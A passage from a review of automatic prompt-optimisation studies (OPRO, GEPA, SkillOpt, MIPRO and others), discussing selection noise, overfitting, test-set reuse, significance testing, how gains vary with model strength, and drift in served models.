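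GEPA did better than expert-written prompts at naming the type of error, for instance scoring 0.51 against 0.41 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For translation and for correcting terminology, most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. GEPA had the advantage of learning from 60% of the labelled data, which an expert in principle doesn't need, but Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues put it at a disadvantage by running it on its lightest setting.

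*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o-mini on six datasets, with 200 test questions each, and found no gain from search over ordinary hand-written prompts. The hand-written prompts averaged 74.5%, and the optimised ones averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on how many questions the search could use. Adding 200 worked examples gave 77.8%, and picking the five most similar examples for each question gave up to 78.3%. The researchers ran significance tests only between the best and second-best configurations on each dataset and found no significant differences, so the 3-point lead of worked examples over hand-written prompts is untested. The design may also have limited the search, because the hand-written prompts called for short answers without explanation and the optimiser model was told to preserve the output format, which left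 little room to add chain of thought.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-line prompt, a manually engineered prompt and the results of two search methods, GEPA and SkillOpt. SkillOpt edits a document of instructions and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a fixed set of selection questions. The table gives test scores in per cent on 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500). The HotpotQA score is F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer.

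| Benchmark and scorer model | One line | Manual | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 75.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 | 78.9 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 |

On the mathematics problems, GEPA gained 5.6 and 7.6 points over the one-line prompt but only 3.6 over the manual one. On HotpotQA, the manual prompt was significantly worse than the one-line prompt, so writing a prompt carefully by hand does not guarantee a strong baseline. Testing several quickly written prompts and using the best as the baseline is safer.

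In some cases search clearly beats the human prompt. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) used GEPA to tune prompts for models that grade customer-service conversations. Accuracy rose from the manual prompt's 58.1% to 73.0% on one grading task and from 68.9% to 88.9% on another, with gains of 3 to 4 points on the other two. The paper's narrow confidence intervals include variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, but not variation from the choice of test examples. Scores such as 51.11%, 77.78% and 88.89% are consistent with a test set of 45 examples, so the test sets may have been small.

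The outcome can also depend on the model. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), people expanded a one-line prompt to about ten lines using notes from expert discussions, and the search method MIPRO expanded the same line to about forty. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the human version raised F1 by 0.06 and MIPRO's version raised it by 0.44. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, the human version raised F1 by 0.09 and MIPRO's version raised it by 0.02.

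### How lucky the best of 1,600 prompts can look

OPRO's default run on GSM8K scores up to 1,600 prompts on 262 training questions. Suppose that every one of those prompts had a true accuracy of 80% and that their errors were independent. A single score would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{262}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. The highest of 1,600 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.4 standard errors above the mean, so the winning prompt would appear to score about 88%. The search would seem to have gained 8 points over a typical prompt when it had gained nothing.

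The effect is much worse with fewer questions. OPRO has at most 50 training questions for a Big-Bench Hard task, and a useless prompt has a true accuracy of 50% on a yes-or-no task. The standard error is then 7.1 points, and the best of 1,600 useless prompts would appear to score about 74%, which is 24 points above its true accuracy.

The number of questions affects selection noise more than the number of prompts does. The best of 16 equally good prompts scores, by chance, an average of 1.8 standard errors above the mean. Trying a hundred times as many prompts would less than double this excess, while using a hundred times as many questions would cut it to a tenth.

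Real searches fall well short of these figures because all prompts in a run face the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every score rises together, which does not help any prompt to win. Only the questions on which prompts disagree can separate them. If *d* is the share of the *n* questions that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong, the part of the standard error that matters for choosing between equally good prompts is

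$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Two prompts with 80% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on 32% of questions, which gives the standard error of 2.5 points above. If they disagree on only 8%, the standard error halves and so does the excess, to about 4 points. If the 1,600 prompts are also just 100 different prompts in 16 almost identical versions each, there are only about 100 chances of a lucky score, and the excess falls further, to about 3 points.

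It also shrinks when prompts truly differ in quality, because a good prompt can then win on merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe this with a standard formula. If the true accuracies of the candidates have a standard deviation *s* and the noise that separates them has a standard deviation *e*, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

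$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

Early in a search, *s* is large because some prompts make the model reason and others don't, so most of the lead is real. As the candidates become variations on the same good idea, *s* shrinks until most of the lead is luck. In OPRO's best-known run, the two leading prompts scored at most 2 points higher in training than in the test, far below the 8 points of the idealised case.

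### Excess scores in actual searches

Hu and Tang measured the excess directly. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of selection questions. They then scored the final instruction on 600 questions not used in the search. They committed to their hypotheses and design in writing beforehand and ran each setting eight times.

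The final score exceeded accuracy on the held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256. On a task of sorting bank customers' requests, the runs with 16 selection questions showed an average gain of 12.5 points, while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

Hu and Tang also examined GEPA, with Qwen3.5-4B as the scorer model and a larger Qwen model as the optimiser. The table compares GEPA's gain, in points, on a validation set of only 16 questions with its gain on 600 held-out questions.

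| Task and starting prompt | Gain in validation | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type, simple prompt | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank requests, simple prompt | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, simple prompt | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Sorting questions by type, strong prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Sorting bank requests, strong prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 |

With 256 validation questions, the two kinds of gain differed by at most 3 points. The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so these results don't undermine its published gains. But they show that a user who trusts the validation score in the optimiser's log can be badly misled, especially when the starting prompt is already good.

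Noise can also harm the search itself. Once the search accepts a prompt with a lucky score, a truly better prompt has to beat that inflated score on the same questions. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, though they could not isolate it from other causes. Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt did not help. Requiring a statistically significant improvement lowered real accuracy on the question-sorting task by 7 and 12 points, compared with keeping whichever prompt scored best. More selection questions raised the real gain on that task, from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smallest model, but not on GSM8K. GEPA's real gains did not grow with more validation questions, perhaps because scoring each prompt then took more evaluations and the search tried fewer prompts.

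Giummarra and colleagues estimated how large a gain luck alone could produce in their searches on DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each search, they took the difference between the chosen prompt's score and the seed's on each question, then subtracted the average difference so that no real gain remained. They randomly flipped the signs of the results and averaged them, once for every candidate the search had scored, and kept the largest average. They repeated this procedure 20,000 times.

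In simulations of SkillOpt on mathematics, luck alone typically produced a gain of 6.2 points. SkillOpt's measured gain was 6.0 points during the search and 0.4 on the test. For GEPA on mathematics, luck produced a gain of more than 4.9 points in only 5% of the simulations. GEPA gained 6.0 points during the search and 4.4 on the test, both on a score that combines accuracy with format and reliability. The simulation treats successive candidates as independent, which they are not, so Giummarra and colleagues use it only as a rough guide.

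### Test sets and OPRO's main table

Testing the winning prompt on new questions removes the bias because its luck on the old ones doesn't affect the new score. That score may still be slightly too high or too low by chance, but these errors average out to zero. The bias appears whenever someone picks among alternatives and reports the winner's score on the data used to pick it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is unrelated to a model memorising its training data.

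*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that selected a prompt using 24 tasks. On 500 tasks about different topics, that prompt raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was solid but smaller than on the 24 tasks, and the researchers attribute the difference to selection on a small sample. Small sets can also hide real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each produced 16 correct answers on 24 development questions, but one produced ten more than the other on the 120 held-out questions.

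A test set loses this protection if researchers use it to choose what to report, as Yang and colleagues did when they picked the prompt for each pair of models in their main GSM8K table. With 1,319 test questions and an accuracy around 80%, the standard error is 1.1 points. If they tested ten equally good prompts for a pair, the best score would overstate accuracy by an average of 1.7 points if the prompts' errors were independent, and by about 1.2 if using the same questions for every prompt halved the variance. With 100 prompts, the overstatement would be 2.8 or 2.0 points.

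This effect hardly matters for PaLM 2-L, where the best prompt was 8.4 points ahead of the best baseline. For text-bison the lead was 2.9 points, and choosing the prompt by its test score could account for half of that or more. That gain was already doubtful because of the change in the prompt's position.

### Does overfitting matter if every prompt overfits?

Selection noise can occur even when the prompt has no fault, because a general instruction can win by luck. In overfitting, the prompt's text suits the questions used in the search but not the rest of the task. In practice, both make the score on new questions lower than the score in the search, and telling them apart usually requires reading the prompt.

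*BayesPO* (2026) gives a clear example of overfitting. Its search used six examples per task, and on one task the new prompt lowered test accuracy from 81% to 49%. The prompt had gained a rule about length that probably held for the six examples but not for others. *TextReg* (2026) reports that overfitted prompts often grow longer as they collect rules that apply only to particular samples. After GEPA tuned prompts on 30 examples, performance fell from 62.4% to 34.0%, which *MAGE* (2026) attributes to overfitting. A drop that large could also come from a damaged answer format, as happened with GEPA's deliberately harmful prompt for AIME-2025.

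Yang and colleagues acknowledge that OPRO's training scores on Big-Bench Hard were often 5 to 20 points above its test scores. They argue that this does little harm if all candidates overfit to a similar extent, because the prompt with the best training score would still have the best test score. As evidence, they report that validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy during the search in two settings where they held out validation questions. They therefore normally used no validation set.

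The appendix to their paper gives training and test accuracy for the prompts OPRO chose and for three prompts that the search didn't choose. The table shows by how many points training accuracy exceeded test accuracy, on average, over the 23 tasks.

| Prompt | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO's winner | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues' phrase | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 3.4 | 1.4 |
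| Empty string | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The winning prompts' training scores exceed their test scores by much more than the other prompts' do. Comparing a winner with a baseline on training scores therefore favours the winner by roughly 5 to 9 points. On text-bison, OPRO's prompts gained an average of 16 points over the empty string on the training questions but only about 8 on the test questions. On PaLM 2-L, they gained 27 points on the training questions and 18 on the test questions.

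Some gaps between training and test accuracy arise because the training questions are easier, not because the search overfits. When text-bison was tested on a task about cause and effect, the winning prompt scored 78.4% in training and 58.0% in the test, but the empty string got the same two scores.

On other tasks, the search selected prompts for gains that appeared only on the training questions. In multi-step arithmetic, text-bison's training accuracy rose from 16% to 32% while its test accuracy fell from 18.5% to 16.5%. On three more text-bison tasks, training accuracy rose by 8 to 20 points but test accuracy did not improve.

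Yang and colleagues' argument therefore holds only partly. Their validation curves show that training scores can guide a search from bad prompts to good ones. But scores on 50 questions can't reliably rank the good prompts, and they overstate the selected prompt's gain over any prompt from outside the search.

### Questions gained and questions lost

An average gain also does not show how many answers changed. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted the test questions whose answers went from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, with an optimised prompt. Their search used GPT-5 as the optimiser model and ran for at most three rounds. Accuracy changes below are in percentage points.

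| Benchmark | Scorer model | Validation change | Test change | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting private data | GPT-4.1 mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Protecting private data | GPT-4o-mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Following precise instructions | GPT-4.1 mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Following precise instructions | GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4.1 mini | −0.7 | +2.3 | 17 | 8 |
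| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| Recognising hearsay evidence | GPT-4.1 mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Recognising hearsay evidence | GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4.1 mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |

A new prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's validation accuracy on the hearsay task from 76% to 96%. On the 49 test questions, it changed 13 results, for a net gain of one correct answer. Little of this turnover seems to come from randomness in the model's output. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on 42 instruction-following questions, only one result changed, while an optimised prompt changed ten.

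The counts also allow a simple significance test. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, each changed question is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Under this test, only two of the nine results in the table are significant at the usual 5% level: the one with 10 gains and no losses, and the one with 12 gains and 2 losses.

The search optimised each MMLU subject separately, and 17 runs returned a changed prompt. Their average gain was 7.9 points on the validation set and 5.2 on the test set, about two thirds as large. Selecting prompts that scored well by luck can't fully explain the drop, because in eight of those runs the program returned the final round's prompt whatever its score, and the average gain still fell from 7.8 points to 3.4. In the nine runs that selected the prompt with the best validation score, it fell only from 8.0 to 6.7.

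With so few runs, the contrast between the two groups may be accidental. But Mitra and Mahmud also showed validation questions to the optimiser model from the second round on, so it could tune the prompt to them. In a separate experiment on hearsay, they showed it the test questions themselves. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when those questions were withheld.

### What a sound measurement needs

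In a sound measurement, the training, validation and test questions are separate, and the researcher scores the chosen prompt and the baselines only once on the test questions. Even a small test set helps. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 extra answers, about a tenth of what the search had used. But an error of 5.7 points is still as large as many published gains.

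Comparing the two prompts question by question makes better use of the same data. If they disagree on a share *d* of *n* test questions, the standard error of a small gain is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

For two prompts with accuracies near 80% on the same 262 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 3.5 percentage points if the scores are treated as independent. It falls to 1.7 points if the prompts are compared question by question and only one of them is right on 8% of the questions. Researchers should run both prompts at about the same time, since companies sometimes change the models behind their services.

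An interval of this kind applies only to one finished prompt. To see what other runs of the search would find, researchers have to repeat the whole search several times. Mitra and Mahmud's main run on hearsay with GPT-4o-mini lost 2.0 points in the test. They then repeated the second and third rounds ten times from the same first-round prompt, five times with their full feedback and five times with less. The average losses were 5.3 and 5.7 points, so the single run had made the method look better than it was.

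Papers that test many combinations of methods and models also need to correct for the number of tests. In Giummarra and colleagues' experiments, SkillOpt's gain of 3.6 points on mathematics with Qwen3.8-27B had a *p*-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold. After correction for the eight main comparisons, it rose to 0.19.

Detecting a small gain takes many test questions. If two prompts disagree on 15% of the questions, a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points requires about 640 questions. OPRO has 200 test questions for most Big-Bench Hard tasks, which gives an interval of plus or minus 5.4 points at the same rate of disagreement. A gain of less than about 5 points on one of those tasks is therefore hard to distinguish from no gain.

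## How the gain depends on the strength of the model

Most of the largest published gains come from models now several generations old. Newer models could gain less because they need less help, or more because they also write better prompts. Many experiments can't separate these effects because they use the same model as both scorer and optimiser. A poor result can then mean that no better prompt exists or that the model failed to write one.

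### Small models that optimise their own prompts

*Revisiting OPRO* tested OPRO on GSM8K with the same model in both roles. The researchers followed Yang and colleagues' method but stopped after 100 steps instead of 200. They compared the result with "Let's think step by step" alone and with that phrase plus two worked examples. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

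| Model | Phrase alone | Phrase and two examples | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b | 24.26 | 24.87 | 29.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.52 | 38.13 | 32.13 |
| LLaMA-2-13b | 32.75 | 37.15 | 31.24 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 39.35 | 48.67 | 27.98 |
| Gemini Pro | 71.29 | 69.67 | 76.92 |

OPRO raised the scores of the weakest and strongest models by about 5.6 points each and lowered those of the three in between. On LLaMA-2-70b, OPRO's prompt scored 11.4 points below the stock phrase and 20.7 below the worked examples, so the model could have scored much higher with a better prompt than the search found. The winning prompt for both LLaMA-2-7b and LLaMA-2-70b was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with arithmetic.

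The researchers also gave LLaMA-2-13b the line-fitting problem from the original OPRO experiments. The response they print contains a claim to have tried gradient descent without success and a request for help finding a better slope and intercept, but no new pair. OPRO can't work with a model that responds to a scored list this way.

LLaMA-2-13b's results also depended heavily on the wording of the meta-prompt, so someone still had to find good wording by hand, but for the meta-prompt instead of the final prompt. Four versions of the meta-prompt led to final prompts that scored 10.4%, 17.6%, 22.8% and 31.2%. The two worst final prompts were "Now, let's try another problem:" and "Congratulations! You're a math genius!"

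*Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) describes more failures of this kind. It tested models with 3 to 9 billion weights on four tasks, starting from hand-written prompts with five worked examples. OPRO lowered the score in nine of the 12 combinations of model and task. On a hate-speech task, Gemma 2 9B fell from 83.0% to zero because the new prompt had replaced the two permitted labels with "Positive" and "Negative". Three further runs ended with the same score. Another optimiser, PromptWizard, copied a training question about cheese sales into the prompt for Llama 3.2 3B. The model responded to that question every time, and its score on the task fell from 24.9 to 2.9.

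When the researchers ran OPRO with the larger Qwen2.5 32B, three of the four scores rose, two of them by 26 and 32 points. Noise may explain some of the small models' failures, because each step scored prompts on only ten randomly drawn training questions, but it can't explain the invalid labels or the cheese question.

Small models did gain from the paper's own search, which makes small edits to a hand-written prompt, such as deleting, swapping or paraphrasing phrases, so the model never has to write a whole prompt. Llama 3 8B had the lowest starting score of the three small models on every task, and on hate speech it rose from 39.1% to 81.3%. Gemma 2 9B, which started at 83.0% on that task, gained 0.7 points. But 39.1% is lower than guessing between two labels would score, so much of Llama's gain probably came from giving answers in the right format.

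A stronger optimiser model often helps too. *GAAPO* (2025) compared several optimisers and found that the reasoning models QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 all produced better prompts than GPT-4o-mini. With QwQ-32B as the optimiser, the best validation score rose from 0.28 to 0.70 in ten rounds. But GPT-4 wrote the weakest of the four prompts that Yang and colleagues found for PaLM 2-L.

### Do weaker models gain more?

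Whether weak or strong models gain more can depend on whether the gain is measured in relative terms or in percentage points. *PRIME* (2026) gave a range of models a structured prompt for running algorithms step by step, which raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 90.0%. The relative gain was much larger for weak models, but the gain in percentage points was roughly constant until scores approached the ceiling. For example, a model that goes from 20% to 60% and one that goes from 50% to 90% both gain 40 points, but the relative gain is 200% for the first and 80% for the second.

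*Knowing How to Edit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same optimisers on two small Llama models and on GPT-4o. Over the seven tasks with results for all three models, TextGrad raised the average score by 2.4 points on Llama 3 8B, 2.1 on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.3 on GPT-4o. The paper's own method, which rewrites the prompt for each question, raised it by 5.1, 4.7 and 5.4 points. The test sets had at most 100 questions, so single results are noisy, but there is no sign in the averages that the stronger model gained less.

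None of the methods improved scores much on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. All three models stayed between 20% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that differences between models are much larger than any gain from prompts. That holds for their puzzles about who is lying, where GPT-4o started 30 points ahead of Llama 3, but not for medical questions, where it started only 4 points ahead and their method added 5 or 6 points to each model.

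Worked examples often help small models more than a new instruction does. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested seven models on sending queries to the right topic and rejecting those that fit none. Worked examples gave the best score on four models and GEPA on none. The largest gains were on models that had rejected too many valid queries under the standard prompt, so the search mostly corrected a bias rather than supplying missing knowledge.

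### Six optimisers on eight chess-playing models

Lesort and colleagues ran an unusually broad comparison of newer models in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They split 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess equally into training and test questions. The scorer model receives a position and a list of the legal moves, and must return one move in a fixed format. A puzzle needs one to five moves and counts as solved only if every move matches the reference solution.

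Most of the eight scorer models were cheap. Seven generate text, while Jev 1.13 is a service that only picks an option from a list. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the optimiser model for every method that needed one. It solved 55.4% of the test puzzles itself, far more than any of the scorer models. Every search started from the prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Lesort and colleagues kept this seed prompt minimal to find out what each method could add, and did not compare the results with expert prompts.

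Two of the six methods change only the worked examples, which they take from the scorer model's own correct answers. One builds a single set, and the other draws 16 sets at random and keeps the best. COPRO has the optimiser model write batches of new instructions and refines those that score highest. SIMBA compares successful and failed responses, then adds a rule or a worked example based on them. The other two methods are GEPA and MIPROv2. Each method ran with its recommended settings, so the budgets were not equal.

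The table gives the average accuracy under the seed prompt, in per cent, and the average change in percentage points over three runs. An asterisk marks gains the researchers found statistically significant, and "same" means that all three runs returned the seed prompt.

| Scorer model | Seed prompt | One set of examples | Best of 16 sets | COPRO | GEPA | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
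| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | +0.6 | +1.5* | +0.4* | +2.0* | +1.3* | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | +1.0* | +1.3* | +0.7* | +2.0* | −0.2 | +0.9* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | same | +0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.8* | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | +6.1* | +6.9* | +2.8 | +0.7 | +6.7* | +7.6* |
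| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | −8.5 | same | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.7 | same |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | −3.0 | −1.3 | same | +0.3 | −2.0 | +0.8 |

Across the eight models, gains did not rise or fall steadily with the starting score. The weakest model and the two strongest gained almost nothing. The third strongest, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, had the largest gain, 7.57 points (about 42 puzzles) with SIMBA. Four models gained significantly from at least one method. No method raised the average for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and adding one set of worked examples lowered its score by 8.5 points.

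Random search over examples gained 0.9 points on average across the eight models, the same as GEPA. But this tie depends on one model, Flash Lite, where random search gained 6.9 points and GEPA gained 0.7. Over the other seven models, GEPA averages 0.9 points and random search 0.1.

The significance tests make the smaller gains look more certain than they are. Lesort and colleagues used Welch's test, which compares two averages given how much repeated runs vary. All the runs used the same 559 test puzzles, so the test doesn't account for chance in which puzzles were chosen. COPRO's gain on Jev is only 0.42 points, or just over two puzzles, but it is marked as significant because Jev's results hardly vary between runs. If two prompts produce different results on 5% of the puzzles, the choice of puzzles alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of about 0.95 points. Most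 of the significant gains on Jev, Qwen and DeepSeek are less than twice that.

The study also does not correct for the number of tests. With 47 comparisons at the 5% level, two or three would be significant by chance if no method worked. The study found 14, so some of the gains are very likely real. However, all the comparisons for one model share the same three baseline runs, so a baseline that was low by chance could make several methods look significant at once. The tests are also one-sided, so they can confirm gains but not losses such as Luna's.

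The gains of 6 to 8 points on Flash Lite are much less likely to be noise. Even if the old and new prompts gave different results on a quarter of the puzzles, the standard error would be about 2.1 points. Four methods also produced gains of this size. Some of the improvement may come from better-formatted answers, because Flash Lite returned an illegal or unreadable move in 4.9% of its answers under the seed prompt.

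Lesort and colleagues also checked which puzzles accounted for the improvement in three of the models that gained. Nearly all of it came from puzzles with a Lichess rating below 2,200. On harder puzzles, the models found individual moves more often but rarely found the whole solution.

Most of these recent models did not reason before they moved. Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per move and Muse Spark about 8,200, while the other five text models wrote 12 to 15, enough for the move itself. The required format also ruled out visible reasoning, so a new prompt was unlikely to introduce it. Neither of the two models that did reason gained significantly from any method.

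### Null results on reasoning models

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, compared four kinds of optimiser on two models with reasoning switched on, Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash and OpenAI's gpt-6. The first treats a prompt as a set of parts, such as a role, constraints and worked examples, and changes one part at a time. The second does the same but uses a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses to decide which parts to change. The other two are GEPA and ESPO.

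On three business-style tasks with qwen3.8-flash, the structured search made almost no difference when it started from the plain seed prompt. It did much worse when preset rules, also based on the model's profile, had changed the prompt first. The table gives average scores on held-out questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Seed prompt | Hand-written prompt | Search from the seed | Search after preset rules |
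|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | .667 | .669 | .666 | .309 |
| Contract extraction | .977 | .978 | .977 | .704 |
| Mathematics | .844 | .844 | .844 | .777 |

The low averages in the last column come from runs that collapsed. In financial analysis, three of five runs ended at .13 or .14, and one of three runs in contract extraction collapsed similarly. None of the 12 runs that started from the unaltered seed prompt collapsed. In the collapsed runs, a user who adopted the search's winning prompt without comparing it with the seed would have lost most of the score.

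GEPA gained .0024 on the financial task with qwen3.8-flash. Yang and Li treat any difference within .01 as noise, because scores varied by up to .007 when they reran the same prompt on the same day.

By default, these experiments used 5 questions to guide the search, 8 to choose the winner and 20 to test it, with a nominal search budget of 8. With 20 test questions, a single answer can change the score by 5 points, so the test could miss a small gain on the wider task even though scores varied little from day to day. The new prompts hardly changed the results on those 20 questions, but a longer search might still have found an improvement.

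The public benchmarks give somewhat stronger evidence. On 190 questions from GPQA Diamond, five methods scored between .853 and .868, and two runs of the same prompt differed by almost as much (.013). None of GEPA's 28 attempts to improve its prompt produced a version that it accepted. On a selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, every method got two or three of 30 held-out questions right. The methods also tied in a second round with 100 questions. On the mathematics competition AIME, the model solved all 60 problems, which left no room for improvement.

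The one large exception is GEPA with gpt-6 on the financial task, where the score rose from .704 to .844. (Yang and Li once give the final score as .891, but their stated gain of .14 matches .844.) The score is partly for format, but accuracy alone also rose, from about .41 to .69. Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of the gain to rules in the new prompt that copied the marking scheme. ESPO found no improvement for the same model and task.

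The size of this gain is uncertain because there were only 20 test questions. Still, one search missed an improvement that another found, as also happened in some of the OPRO runs.

### When the served model changes

A gain can also appear or disappear because the company that runs a model has changed something. Yang and Li ran one 931-character prompt on GPQA Diamond and got scores of .873 and .886. They ran the same prompt 48 hours later and got .650. Results got worse on 74 questions and better on only 6, which is far too one-sided to be random variation. Later checks gave the original high scores again, and Yang and Li attribute the drop to a temporary change to the service.

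That drop of more than 20 points is larger than most of the gains from prompt search on recent models. If someone had measured the baseline on one day and the optimised prompt on the other, the search would have seemed to cause a large loss or a large gain, depending on which was measured on the good day.

Yang and Li also used gpt-6 through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several companies' models. During outages, the gateway sent some requests to an unidentified model without warning. They discovered this from the model name attached to each response and discarded the affected results. These included the structured searches on the financial task, so those searches cannot be compared with GEPA's gain there. Another endpoint, marketed as an independent model, was actually qwen3.8-flash under a different name.

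Drift does not seem to have been a major problem in the chess study. Lesort and colleagues ran their baselines on three dates, and no model's scores had a standard deviation above 1.5 points.

### Why gains shrink on newer models

The simplest explanation is saturation, since no prompt can add much when a model already answers nearly everything correctly. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) ran GEPA on a wide range of models in a multi-agent task. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect validation score throughout. The small Qwen3-4B rose from 34.8% to 68.5% on average, but its results varied widely between runs, and its success rate on new cases was 42.2%, with a standard deviation of 36.6 points.

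Saturation can't explain the other null results, since Luna failed on 68% of the chess puzzles and qwen3.8-flash got at least 90% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions wrong. But a low score doesn't guarantee that a better prompt can raise it, because a general instruction won't give a model a fact it doesn't know or the ability to calculate a long chess combination.

Newer models may also gain less because their training already includes the reasoning that older models needed a prompt to produce. Kojima's phrase and OPRO's best prompts for GSM8K worked largely by making the model write out its steps. Prompt search still finds such instructions for models without this training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used GEPA to search for the opening words of the response in two models with no instruction training, and for both it found an explicit instruction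 to reason.

Results on HotpotQA fit this explanation. Han and Kim (2026) found in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* that GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad raised the share of exactly correct answers by 21 to 34 points. The new prompts made the model reason before giving the required output. But GEPA gained nothing on HotpotQA when Giummarra and colleagues tested it on two models that reason by default. In a pilot with a carefully written seed prompt, GEPA scored 1,290 answers and then returned the seed, and SkillOpt rejected all 20 edits it tried. The two studies differ in more than the models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference in results.

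Reasoning models can still gain in other ways. GEPA raised the scores of both models tested by Giummarra and colleagues by at least 5.6 points on competition mathematics, though DeepSeek V4 Flash improved mainly because more of its answers were finished and correctly formatted. *PromptFlow* (2025) found larger gains in text classification and in finding names in text for the reasoning model QwQ-32B than for Qwen-Max, which does not reason by default, but it compared only one model of each kind.

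A third possibility is that newer models understand plain instructions better, so rewriting the instructions helps less. Anand and Chattaraj tested this in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), using prompts that combined up to 20 requirements, such as a word limit, a heading and output in valid JSON. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganise each list once, without any search. For lists of 8 to 20 requirements, this raised the share of requirements met by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Sonnet, the strongest of the three at this task, the share fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

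Padding the original list or sorting it by category helped the weaker models much less than the rewrite did, so extra length and a new order did not explain the gains. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model organises the requirements on its own as it reads. With lists of 20 requirements, they found a similar pattern within each company's range of models. The rewrite raised the score of Anthropic's small Haiku model by 9 points and lowered that of its large Opus model by 2. OpenAI's smallest model, however, gained less than its middle one, 6.0 points against 11.8, so a model can also be too weak to benefit fully.

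Studies disagree on whether stronger models are less sensitive to prompt wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity falls as models get larger and after instruction training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that instruction training raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity. In one study it cites, the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly from the 7B to the 70B version of Llama 2, from 0.133 to 0.156. Even a model with low sensitivity may have room to improve, because it can respond similarly to many ordinary phrasings and still do better with a prompt that supplies something they all lack.

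## What the winning prompts change

To find what caused a gain, researchers have to read the winning prompts and the responses to them, or change one part of the search and see whether the gain remains.

### Reasoning before the answer

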